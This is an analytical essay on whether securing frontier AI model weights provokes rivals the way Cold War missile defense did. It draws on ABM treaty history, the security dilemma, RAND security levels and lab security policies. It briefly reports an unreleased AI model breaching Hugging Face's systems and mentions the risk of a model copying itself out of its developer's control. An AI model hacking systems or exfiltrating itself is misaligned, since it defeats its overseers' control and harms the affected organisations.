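# Where the missile defense analogy breaks down for AI model weight security

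## What is the comparison between missile defense and weight security?

Weight security is the effort to stop people from copying the files that make up a trained AI model. Companies do most of this work, largely to protect what they sell. But if advanced AI becomes a source of national power, a country that secures its best models may also worry its rivals. Some people now compare that worry with the one missile defense caused during the Cold War, when strategists feared that a country with good enough defenses might be tempted to attack, expecting to block any retaliation.

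### Model weights and their theft

A trained AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. During training, software runs the model on huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Nearly all the money for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is spent before the weights are finished, on chips, electricity, data, salaries and failed experiments. The finished weights can be saved as a file. One trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

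Whoever copies that file can run the model without paying to train it. They can also train it further, for instance to remove the refusals the developer built in. The developer still has the original and may never notice the theft. But the thief would need a great many chips to run a large model for many users, and the file doesn't contain the code or know-how needed to produce the next model.

Weight security is meant to prevent attackers from copying a model's weights. Developers encrypt the weights, restrict which employees can access them, vet those employees, and cap the amount of data that can leave the building, so that two terabytes cannot be taken out unnoticed. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, grades such measures by the strongest attacker they should stop. These measures cannot prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, because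 it doesn't require access to the weights.

Hardening is broader than weight security and covers every measure that protects an AI project against theft, spying or sabotage. It includes concrete around a datacenter, backup power, and defenses against cyberattacks meant to ruin a training run. Some measures serve several purposes, since a network that keeps out thieves will also keep out some saboteurs. But a developer could make its weights almost impossible to copy while keeping them in a building that a single missile would destroy, so an objection to fortified datacenters does not necessarily apply to weight security.

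### Why a shield could look like preparation for attack

A state's retaliatory force is the nuclear weapons it could still fire after absorbing a first strike. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, built American policy on this force. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he defined "assured destruction" as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any attacker even after a surprise attack, and "first-strike capability" as the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory force. He said that the United States had more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, with an average yield above one megaton, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

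When both sides have such a force, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, in which each can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. Starting an attack would then be suicidal for either side. Uncomfortably, each side's safety depends on leaving its own cities exposed.

An example with invented numbers shows how missile defense could upset this. Suppose that countries A and B have 1,000 missiles each, and that A builds interceptors able to stop 100. If B attacks with everything, 900 missiles still arrive, so A's shield makes almost no difference. If A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's missiles on the ground, B can answer with only 100, and the interceptors stop them all. Real interceptors miss, but in general a modest shield helps a country far more if it strikes first than if it waits. B's planners therefore have to consider whether A intends to use its interceptors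 for defense or to support a first strike.

George Kistiakowsky, formerly President Eisenhower's science adviser, argued against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems at a White House meeting in January 1967. According to notes held by the National Security Archive (1967), he said that deterrence was meant to prevent a nuclear war, whereas deploying an ABM system amounted to preparing for one.

### The quarrel over ABM, 1966 to 2002

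McNamara based his case less on the first strike than on the arms race. The Soviet Union had begun building an ABM system around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American one, the Nike-X, with local defenses for 25 cities. In late 1966, in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he listed five purposes such a system might serve and firmly rejected one, protecting American cities against a heavy Soviet attack. He reasoned that the Soviet Union needed an assured destruction force just as the United States did. It would therefore enlarge its offensive force until it could overwhelm the defense, leaving Americans no safer and no better protected if war came.

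There was some evidence for the prediction, because the United States was already behaving this way. In the same memorandum, McNamara put American spending on devices to help missiles get past defenses at about $1.2 billion over five or six years. He also listed a new version of the Minuteman missile, with three separately aimed warheads, as one of the measures for offsetting changes in Soviet forces.

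At a London news conference in February 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin denied that defensive systems cause arms races and called them "a factor preventing the annihilation of people," as Anderson (1967) reported in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*. According to an American official's notes on his private talks with British ministers, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he fully understood that one side's defenses stimulate the other side's offense. But he rejected the conclusion McNamara drew from this. He asked whether a country that based itself on offensive systems was more conducive to peace than one that based itself on defensive systems, and he thought it misanthropic to prefer offensive missiles because they were cheaper.

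McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin in person that June, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Benjamin Read, a senior State Department official, recorded the exchanges in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*. Kosygin argued that the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason" did far more than ABMs to cause tension, and he would discuss limits only if they covered both offensive weapons and ABMs.

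Kosygin was defending a system that his own country was building, so his words are weak evidence of how Moscow would have reacted to a large American missile defense. But they do show that the idea of defense as provocation was not self-evident, even in the case that later became the textbook example, and that American strategists had to argue for it.

The U.S. government did not fully act on the argument either. In September 1967 McNamara warned that a heavy American system would lead the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to cancel it out. In the same speech, he committed the country to a lighter system to defend against China (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967). Some observers saw the decision as a diplomatic move. A RAND expert told Time, in *The Missing Card*, that the United States had lacked a card to play and now had one. Senator Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, opposed a heavy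 system as likely to set off a new round of the arms race but hoped that a light one might lead to negotiations.

According to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, the two governments negotiated for a year and a half before agreeing, in May 1971, to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defense, together with some restrictions on offensive weapons. They concluded the ABM Treaty in 1972. It banned defense of the whole national territory and allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per side. The treaty thus kept defenses small enough for a retaliatory force to overwhelm easily. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

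### The security dilemma

People who call a defense provocative usually rely on a theory from the political scientist Robert Jervis. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how, because no authority stands above states to protect them, many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. This problem is mostly absent from private life. Jervis observed that when a householder puts bars on the windows, only criminals have cause for alarm. Britain, by contrast, needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the Admiralty intended.

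Jervis thought that the severity of the dilemma varies, and he traced the variation to two things.

One is whether defense has the advantage over offense, which he divided into a question about money and a question about timing. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense, each side can match the other's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the arms race subsides. If absorbing an attack is better than striking first, neither side feels pressure to attack in a crisis. Before 1914, European governments believed the opposite about timing. They expected whoever moved first to win the next war, so they felt pressure to move once war seemed likely.

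His other variable is whether defensive measures can be told apart from offensive ones. Jervis argued that when they can, the dilemma nearly disappears, because a state can protect itself without acquiring the means to attack. Peaceful states can then recognize each other, and they get some warning when a neighbor starts to buy offensive weapons. He acknowledged that the distinction is not always easy to draw, quoting the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis replied, in effect, that some cases are still clear. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy anyone's land, so a state that relied on them alone would pose little threat.

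Two of Jervis's examples support those who distrust shields. In 1936, by Churchill's account, the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border and the countries of Central Europe saw that France could no longer march in, they would "begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies." The forts were immobile, but they freed Germany to press its neighbors to the east. In the second example, two nuclear powers are vulnerable to each other, and the weapons that count as offensive are "those that provide defense." A state that could keep its own population safe could use threats to change the status quo, and Jervis named the wish to prevent this as one of the reasons for the ABM agreements.

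Protection can alarm a rival even if it can't hurt anyone. Whether it does depends on what the rival was relying on and whether the protection takes that away.

### The comparison as an argument

Some writers on AI deterrence have compared fortified datacenters to missile defense, but nobody seems to have worked out the comparison for model weights. The version below is a reconstruction. Its third premise comes from published work on AI and strategy, and the rest is filled in by analogy.

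1. The country or company that leads in AI protects its model weights.
2. The protection makes its lead safe, because rivals can no longer catch up by theft.
3. A safe lead could grow into dominance over those rivals.
4. A rival that sees this coming has the same kind of reason to fear the protection as a nuclear state has to fear missile defense.
5. Therefore weight security is provocative: it gives rivals a reason to arm, race or attack when they otherwise would not.

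Premise 1 describes what leading developers at least attempt, and it can stand, although no protection is perfect.

Premise 3 has serious defenders and critics. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work might give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would upset the nuclear balance and leave its rivals subject to its will. The political scientist James Fearon, in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that even very advanced AI would not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense, because no one could test such a system under real conditions and the other side could respond with decoys and alternative means of delivery. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders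 act on what they believe, so fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough was a fantasy. Since the comparison requires only that rivals think dominance is possible, Premise 3 can be granted for the sake of argument.

Premises 2 and 4 are the ones to test. A rival can keep up with a leader by stealing its weights, but it may also train its own models, hire away researchers or distill from the leader's public products. Securing the weights does not make the lead safe if those other routes stay open, and it changes little if the rival could never have counted on stealing the weights.

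Premise 4 relies on the Cold War analogy. Mueller describes a fear of what a rival's AI might be able to do. Fearing a rival's weight security is different, and a state would have reason to do so only if being unable to steal the weights deprived it of something comparable to the power to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues are alarmed about dominance, yet they urge states to protect the weights of the most advanced models to keep them from terrorist groups and small pariah states.

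The premise would have to be assessed separately if "hardening" replaced "weight security" in the list. Making a datacenter impossible to sabotage does take away a power that rivals may already have. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the threat of sabotage is what restrains a bid for dominance.

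## What does each defense take away from a rival?

Premise 4 is that rivals have the same kind of reason to fear both defenses. We can test this with simple arithmetic by calculating how much each defense takes away from a rival. The figures in both examples are invented to illustrate the pattern.

### What interceptors remove

In the earlier example, country A's interceptors never missed. Suppose instead that each of its 100 interceptors has an 80% chance of stopping one warhead, and that country B has 1,000 warheads. If B launches all of them, the interceptors stop about 80 and about 920 land. If A has already destroyed 900 on the ground, B can launch only 100. The interceptors again stop about 80, and about 20 land. The same equipment stops 8% of B's full attack but 80% of its retaliation, so it is most useful to a country that plans to strike first.

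B's planners would also compare firing first with waiting. Without the shield, B lands 1,000 warheads if it fires first and 100 if it waits to be hit. With the shield, it lands 920 or 20. The shield therefore raises the advantage of firing first from 10 times as many warheads to 46 times as many. B can respond by building more missiles or by planning to launch at the first sign of trouble. NIPP (2025), an American defense think tank, treats these reactions separately, as arms racing and as pressure to strike first in a crisis, when it sets out the traditional case against shielding the United States from Russia and China.

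The political scientists Lieber and Press list missile defenses among the investments the United States made after the early 1960s, as it tried to escape mutual vulnerability and regain nuclear dominance. Their list also includes more accurate missiles and submarines that trailed Soviet missile submarines. A Soviet planner who looked at all of these had reason to see interceptors as part of an attack, meant to shoot down the Soviet missiles that survived a first strike.

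### What secure weights withhold

Now suppose that B's AI developers trail A's by 12 months when they rely on their own work, and that a successful theft of A's weights would cut the gap to 3 months. If B has a 0.6 chance of pulling off the theft, the expected gap is:

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.6 months

A then improves its security, and B's chance of success falls to 0.1:

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.1 months

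The improvement in security sets B back four and a half months on average, but B can still land 1,000 warheads if it fires first and 100 if A does. Even perfect security would leave B no more than 12 months behind, because B can get that close through its own efforts, and it can shorten that gap by working harder.

The 12-month figure is not wildly unrealistic. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cited expert estimates that Chinese AI lagged American AI by 7 to 10 months. That lag already reflects any gains from theft or distillation, so it may be longer without them. The fall in the chance of theft from 0.6 to 0.1 is more doubtful. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagrees with people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers,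 or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He grants that their view is reasonable, since an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once, but he considers weights a good target for protection. If the doomers are right, the chance of theft hardly falls, so B loses very little.

The 3-month lag may understate how far behind B is if B is short of chips, because it might run far fewer copies of A's model even after stealing it. According to an article in Just Security, as AI systems take on the work of employees, computing capacity could determine both how many of these workers a country can deploy and how skilled each one is.

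Interceptors take away part of a force that B built, controls and relies on to survive, while weight security keeps B from stealing A's weights, which might have saved B some of the work of developing its own model.

### Theft as insurance

That distinction can be challenged, because a state can rely on something it has never held. B may choose not to match A's spending on AI because it believes its spies will steal any breakthrough A makes. Theft is then a kind of insurance against being dominated. When A secures its weights, B loses that insurance and is worse off even if A never makes a breakthrough. This is true even if B had no right to the weights, because B's planners care about what they can expect to have, and by that measure they have lost four and a half months.

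Some evidence suggests that people who think about AI races think this way. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants played out the development of advanced AI, and lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all the games. Players who had neglected security often learned late in the game that their lead might have been worthless. But players risk nothing outside the game when they steal, and frequent theft doesn't show that anyone had staked their survival on it.

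In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) attributes more commercial motives to China, the most obvious real candidate for such a rival. Apart from uses in cyber operations, he thinks China may want to steal American AI technology to lift its own industry and to undercut American markets and influence. He also thinks China has a different goal from American companies, which are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) more or less regardless of cost. He describes AGI as AI that could replace huge parts of the workforce and improve itself. If he is right, a China without access to American weights would mainly lose business and influence. China's view could change if its leaders decided that AGI would determine which country dominates the other.

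The insurance argument has some support from writers who doubt that anyone who wins an AI race can stay ahead for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft is one reason a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, and that operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could also erase much of a lead. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that AI knowledge leaks because competitors rapidly copy and distill it. But *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that AI may help developers learn to stop cyberattacks reliably, which would leave rivals less reassured that they could limit a leader's advantage through theft.

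Still, the ability to steal A's weights is unreliable protection for B. A can block the theft without notice, and B may not find out until it tries, whereas B controls its own missiles. A government that believed its survival was at stake would be reckless to depend on theft, and the best-documented case of a great power stealing a strategic technology suggests that governments know this.

### What espionage did for the Soviet bomb

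Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 as a member of the British mission and passed what he learned to the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* that Fuchs reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously. This was a serious problem for a bomb designer, and Soviet physicists couldn't have discovered it themselves because they had no plutonium to measure. Fuchs also supplied a fairly detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet designer, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. They tested their copy in August 1949.

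Estimates of the time saved are closer together than one might expect:

- In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) concluded that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The committee's staff added that they did not mean Russia could never have broken the American monopoly unaided.
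- Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book on the subject, says that on the best estimates the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one.

Dean and the committee were guessing about a closed country during a spy scandal. Holloway had access to Soviet archives and interviewed many of the people involved, so his figure deserves the most weight. But Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can quantify the saving, because Soviet scientists didn't fully trust the stolen information and independently redid the work.

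Taking Holloway's dates at face value, the Soviet Union would have trailed the United States by six or seven years without theft, but it trailed by four. Theft therefore closed about a third of the gap. It didn't close more because the design is the easier part of a bomb. Most of the labor goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, as Wellerstein points out, and the Soviet Union had to work out most of that process itself. It was also very short of ore. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, reports that the Americans had secretly cornered 97% of the world's known uranium. When Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945, Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That find may have saved nearly as much time as some estimates attribute to Fuchs's spying. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in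 some way, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

Stolen weights might be worth more than a stolen blueprint because a thief can use them without redoing the training, whereas Kurchatov's teams still had to build everything Fuchs described. The thief would still need chips, as the Soviets needed uranium, but one who already has plenty could close more than a third of the gap. The Soviet figure is more useful as a reason not to assume that theft makes two sides equal than as a forecast for AI.

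The case also fits poorly with the idea of theft as insurance. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected disinformation. Stalin made the bomb a crash program only after Hiroshima. By then he had a spy at Los Alamos and a good description of the weapon, yet he still told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Espionage sped up Stalin's program but did not persuade him that he could do less, and it was useful only because the program had physicists able to exploit it.

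### Racing and attacking

Some people who worry about AI instead conclude from the insurance argument that weight security may encourage a race. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's weights, the winner won't be the only one with the technology for long, so winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Better security reverses both effects. In the invented example, it raises A's expected time ahead by about two-thirds, from 6.6 months to 11.1, so A gains more from being first and B has more to fear from coming second.

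In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan takes the reasoning to its extremes by comparing two imaginary worlds. In the first, anyone can easily steal any model, so training one brings no profit or military advantage, and AGI arrives only if some rich group pays for it as philanthropy. In the second, theft is impossible, and the first company or country to reach AGI could essentially dominate everyone else, which gives everybody a huge incentive to invest and race. Jordan places the real world between the two and concludes that each step toward security makes racing more attractive.

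He believes states could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies. By his reasoning, nobody should pay to develop AGI under those conditions, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with AGI as its explicit goal. He can suggest only that investors may have the same reason as the people who fund open-source models, and he finds that reason mysterious too.

Theft probably destroys less of the winner's return than Jordan assumes, which would partly solve his puzzle. A thief without enough chips can't serve the same customers, and a stolen model starts to go out of date when the next one appears. But this also weakens his argument, because if theft takes only a modest part of the return, better security can restore only that much. Jordan also leaves misuse out of the comparison, and says that anyone mainly worried about it has a much stronger case for improving security.

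It is not clear that theft slows a race once it has happened. Fuchs signed a confession in January 1950, and four days later President Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the espionage affected that decision but says the revelations definitely influenced his second directive. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts, the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power and set off a sprint. A leader that has just lost its advantage may feel it has to speed up, while one with a safe lead could give up some of it to be more cautious. So weight security can both slow a race and speed it up, and which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the leader would use the extra time to slow down.

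If weight security does encourage racing on balance, it would meet part of the definition of "provocative", because a rival would spend more than it otherwise would. But that would not show that the rival has a reason to attack, which is what made missile defense so frightening.

Missile defense puts pressure on B to attack because B fears that waiting will leave it with 20 warheads instead of 920. When A secures its weights, B's missiles don't immediately become less useful, and B gains nothing in a crisis by firing them an hour earlier. A's retaliatory force is intact, so war is as suicidal for B as it was before. If B expects to fall steadily further behind, it could still have a less urgent, preventive motive to choose a confrontation now over a worse one later. But that motive comes from the prospect of A's AI, and weight security adds to it only by making A's lead last longer.

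The years of American nuclear monopoly suggest how a worried laggard behaves. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's judgment that the danger for Stalin was "not the atomic bomb as such, but the American monopoly of the bomb." This is the fear that the insurance argument predicts. Stalin responded by building his own bomb and refusing to look intimidated, even to the point of blockading Berlin. He did not start a war with the United States, and Holloway says Stalin expected the next great war to be twenty or thirty years away. Some of the talk of preventive attack was aimed at the country catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. A theft that helps a laggard catch up faster could therefore conceivably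 put it in more danger.

We should not infer too much from Stalin's patience. He could wait because the American lead was not yet decisive. Fuchs had told him that the Americans had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union.

### When the difference disappears

If a lead in AI proves decisive, the contrast between the two defenses could fail. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent still works. Under a strategic monopoly, that deterrent no longer works. AI might defeat it by making the ocean "transparent" so that submarines can be found, by locating every mobile missile launcher, or by producing an anti-ballistic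 missile system good enough to eliminate the other side's ability to strike back.

Subnuclear dominance would be a disaster for B, and B might well race to avoid it. But B would still have the deterrent that makes attacking it suicidal. For weight security to threaten B as missile defense does, A's lead must enable it to cancel that deterrent, and A must reach that point before B catches up. This condition is an inference, not a published result. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate it, giving the chance that B is still behind when A is ready to cancel its deterrent.

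| Months A needs to turn its lead into a way of canceling B's deterrent | Chance that B is still behind, if theft succeeds 60% of the time | Chance that B is still behind, if theft succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 40% | 90% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% |

Weight security changes the outcome only if A needs between 3 and 12 months to neutralize B's deterrent. If A needs only 2 months, B loses its deterrent even with the stolen weights, because theft leaves it 3 months behind. If A needs 24, B catches up without stealing anything. At 9 months, better security raises the chance that B loses its deterrent from 40% to 90%, which gives B a reason to act while its missiles still deter A.

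How long A would need is mostly guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI takes over AI research and speeds it up tenfold, a decade of development could fit into a year. At that rate, a gap of 11.1 months would equal about nine years of ordinary progress. But this is progress in AI, and to hunt submarines a state would also have to build sensors and weapons, put them in place, and trust them enough to bet its cities on their working the first time. Fearon's objection about testing applies fully here. It seems unlikely that anyone could do all of that in under a year, but B's leaders might not want to rely on that judgment.

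They would also be listening to what people in A say. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay urging American AI companies to protect their secrets from foreign espionage, bases its case partly on the claim that superintelligence will be "utterly decisive in international military competition." A rival that believes this has a reason to fear the security measures, because being without those secrets would be dangerous. If A's AI did go on to design a missile defense that worked, B would face the original missile defense problem, and the secured weights would be one reason it had no answer in time.

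## Does it matter that weights are commercial property that criminals also want?

A second difference between the two defenses is that B's leaders can infer little about the intentions of A's government from the security of A's weights. A national missile defense has no commercial use, and only governments own missiles that can cross an ocean, so a country that builds interceptors must have other governments in mind. An AI company would protect its weights even if its country had no foreign rivals, because they are very expensive to produce, a domestic competitor could use them immediately, and a criminal could sell them or demand money not to publish them.

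Companies in other fields behave the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who campaigns for tighter security at AI companies, points to trading firms that manage to keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Intruders do reach AI companies, too. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post about protecting unreleased models, describes a reported breach at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026. Unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only on a limited basis. They were able to use the model but did not get a copy of its weights.

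But a company will stop adding security once the next measure costs more than the thefts it would prevent. A rival could reasonably wonder why a site was built to a much higher standard than that, so it matters which attackers the company is trying to keep out.

### The attackers each level should stop

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual scale for rating how well a company protects its weights. It identifies 38 ways to attack them and sorts attackers into five classes by their skill, numbers, time and money. A company reaches a given security level when it could probably defeat attackers of the matching class.

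| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
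| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

A company has its own reasons to fear everyone in the first three rows. The attackers in the last two rows are mostly states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements for datacenters, describes attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of anything public. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

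The table's boundary between criminals and states may shift. A gang won't spend more than it expects to earn, but a frontier model's weights could be worth far more than $1 million, especially if a foreign government is the buyer. AI may also be making break-ins cheaper. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If criminals obtain models that capable of hacking, they could mount attacks that used to require a state agency. That would give companies a commercial reason to go beyond SL3.

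### What the leading developers commit to

Three of the leading American developers have published policies on how they protect their weights. None of them promises, on its own, to keep out the strongest states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections. An earlier version of the policy required models under the ASL-3 security standard to be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal their weights. In May 2025, Anthropic (2026) narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. The policy includes security at about SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks developers should reach that level once their models could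 replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams.

Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its old policy went further. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if the required protections weren't in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

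Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For models that could seriously help people misuse chemical, biological or nuclear materials, it recommends "Security level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google reasons that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. The framework recommends the same level for models that greatly assist cyberattacks. Google grants that well-resourced states might want those weights, but thinks stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much.

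Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost. Google says the whole field must adopt SL4 together. It may accept weaker security if it concludes that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. A government determined to keep a decisive lead would be unlikely to allow its companies that choice.

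OpenAI does not tie its security measures to RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, screens staff, and restricts what can leave the environments where its models run. Outside assessors check the program against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, standards that ordinary software companies use to reassure their customers. The same program protects weights, training data and customer data. A separate policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" capabilities. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this policy after concluding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

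These policies look like those of businesses that weigh security against speed. That is some evidence for the commercial explanation, but not proof, because a company's actual security may exceed its public minimum, as Google says its own often does.

The minimum may also rise. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to harden its internal systems substantially by July 2027 against attempts to compromise its weights or its training. In May 2026, it still doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. Anthropic explains in *Previous goals* (2026) that it is doing this because the world's best-resourced attackers may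 one day target it.

Commercial motives appear too weak to fund some security measures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, calls for public investment in measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially." The participants' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit if governments follow the advice. But Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument, that security which slows a company's research by 10% may hurt it against its competitors even if the country as a whole would gain.

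If a government pays for the difference, B can no longer attribute the security to the company's business interests and has to ask why the government thought it was worth the money.

### What a rival can infer

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much B should learn from what it sees. Let D stand for "A's government seeks dominance" and S for the security that B observes. Then:

P(D given S) = P(S given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(S given D) × P(D) + P(S given not D) × P(not D)]

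The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose B starts with a 0.3 probability that A's government seeks dominance, as if 300 of 1,000 countries in A's position sought dominance and 700 did not.

Suppose that ordinary commercial security turns up in 95% of the countries that seek dominance and 90% of the others. That makes 285 dominance seekers and 630 others. Among all the countries with ordinary security, the share that seek dominance is:

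285 ÷ (285 + 630) = 0.31

B has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that A builds a sealed site designed to keep out the strongest states, and that 60% of dominance seekers would do this but only 15% of the others. That makes 180 and 105:

180 ÷ (180 + 105) = 0.63

B's estimate has doubled. The sealed site is strong evidence because dominance seekers are four times as likely as others to build one, while both groups are nearly equally likely to have ordinary security.

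Ordinary security doesn't reassure B, either. If B had started with a probability of 0.7, the same calculation would have raised it to 0.71. Because A's companies have a commercial motive to protect their weights, their security is uninformative, and a government that already distrusts A will find no reason in it to change its mind.

The figure for the sealed site also depends on how many innocent reasons there are to build one, since a site can look fairly unremarkable when every country has a reason to build it. One such reason would be the threat from criminals equipped with strong AI. Another is the risk of a model copying itself out of its developer's control, which Google notes its security measures also guard against. Suppose these dangers grow until 80% of dominance seekers and 50% of the others build sealed sites. On seeing one, B would then estimate the probability that its builder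 seeks dominance at 240 ÷ (240 + 350), or about 0.41.

A developer could also add measures that would make little sense in a bid for dominance. Anthropic recommends that AI companies adopt controls strong enough to stop their own chief executives from getting around the rules on how people may use their models. Someone who planned to use AI to dominate others would probably not want to restrict the people in charge. But rivals would need a way to confirm that the controls existed, and a government that took over the company could presumably remove them.

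### Defenses supposedly aimed at someone else

The history of missile defense is the main reason to doubt that innocent motives are enough to reassure rivals. American governments have twice justified a national system by pointing to a weaker third country, and neither justification resolved the stronger rivals' concerns.

The light system against China that McNamara announced in September 1967 was called Sentinel. China had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb three months before the speech, but it did not yet have a missile that could reach the United States. Yet McNamara said in the speech that one benefit of the system would be extra protection for American Minuteman missiles against a Soviet attack, and he warned of pressure to expand it into a heavy system directed at the Soviet Union.

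A Soviet planner could thus worry about Sentinel without doubting McNamara's word. Its radars and interceptors would work just as well against Soviet warheads, up to the number they could handle, and the next president might want to use them differently. Within 18 months, in March 1969, President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and changed its main purpose from protecting cities to protecting missile fields, using much the same equipment. The ABM Treaty that the two governments negotiated limited any system built to counter strategic missiles, with no exception for defenses against third countries.

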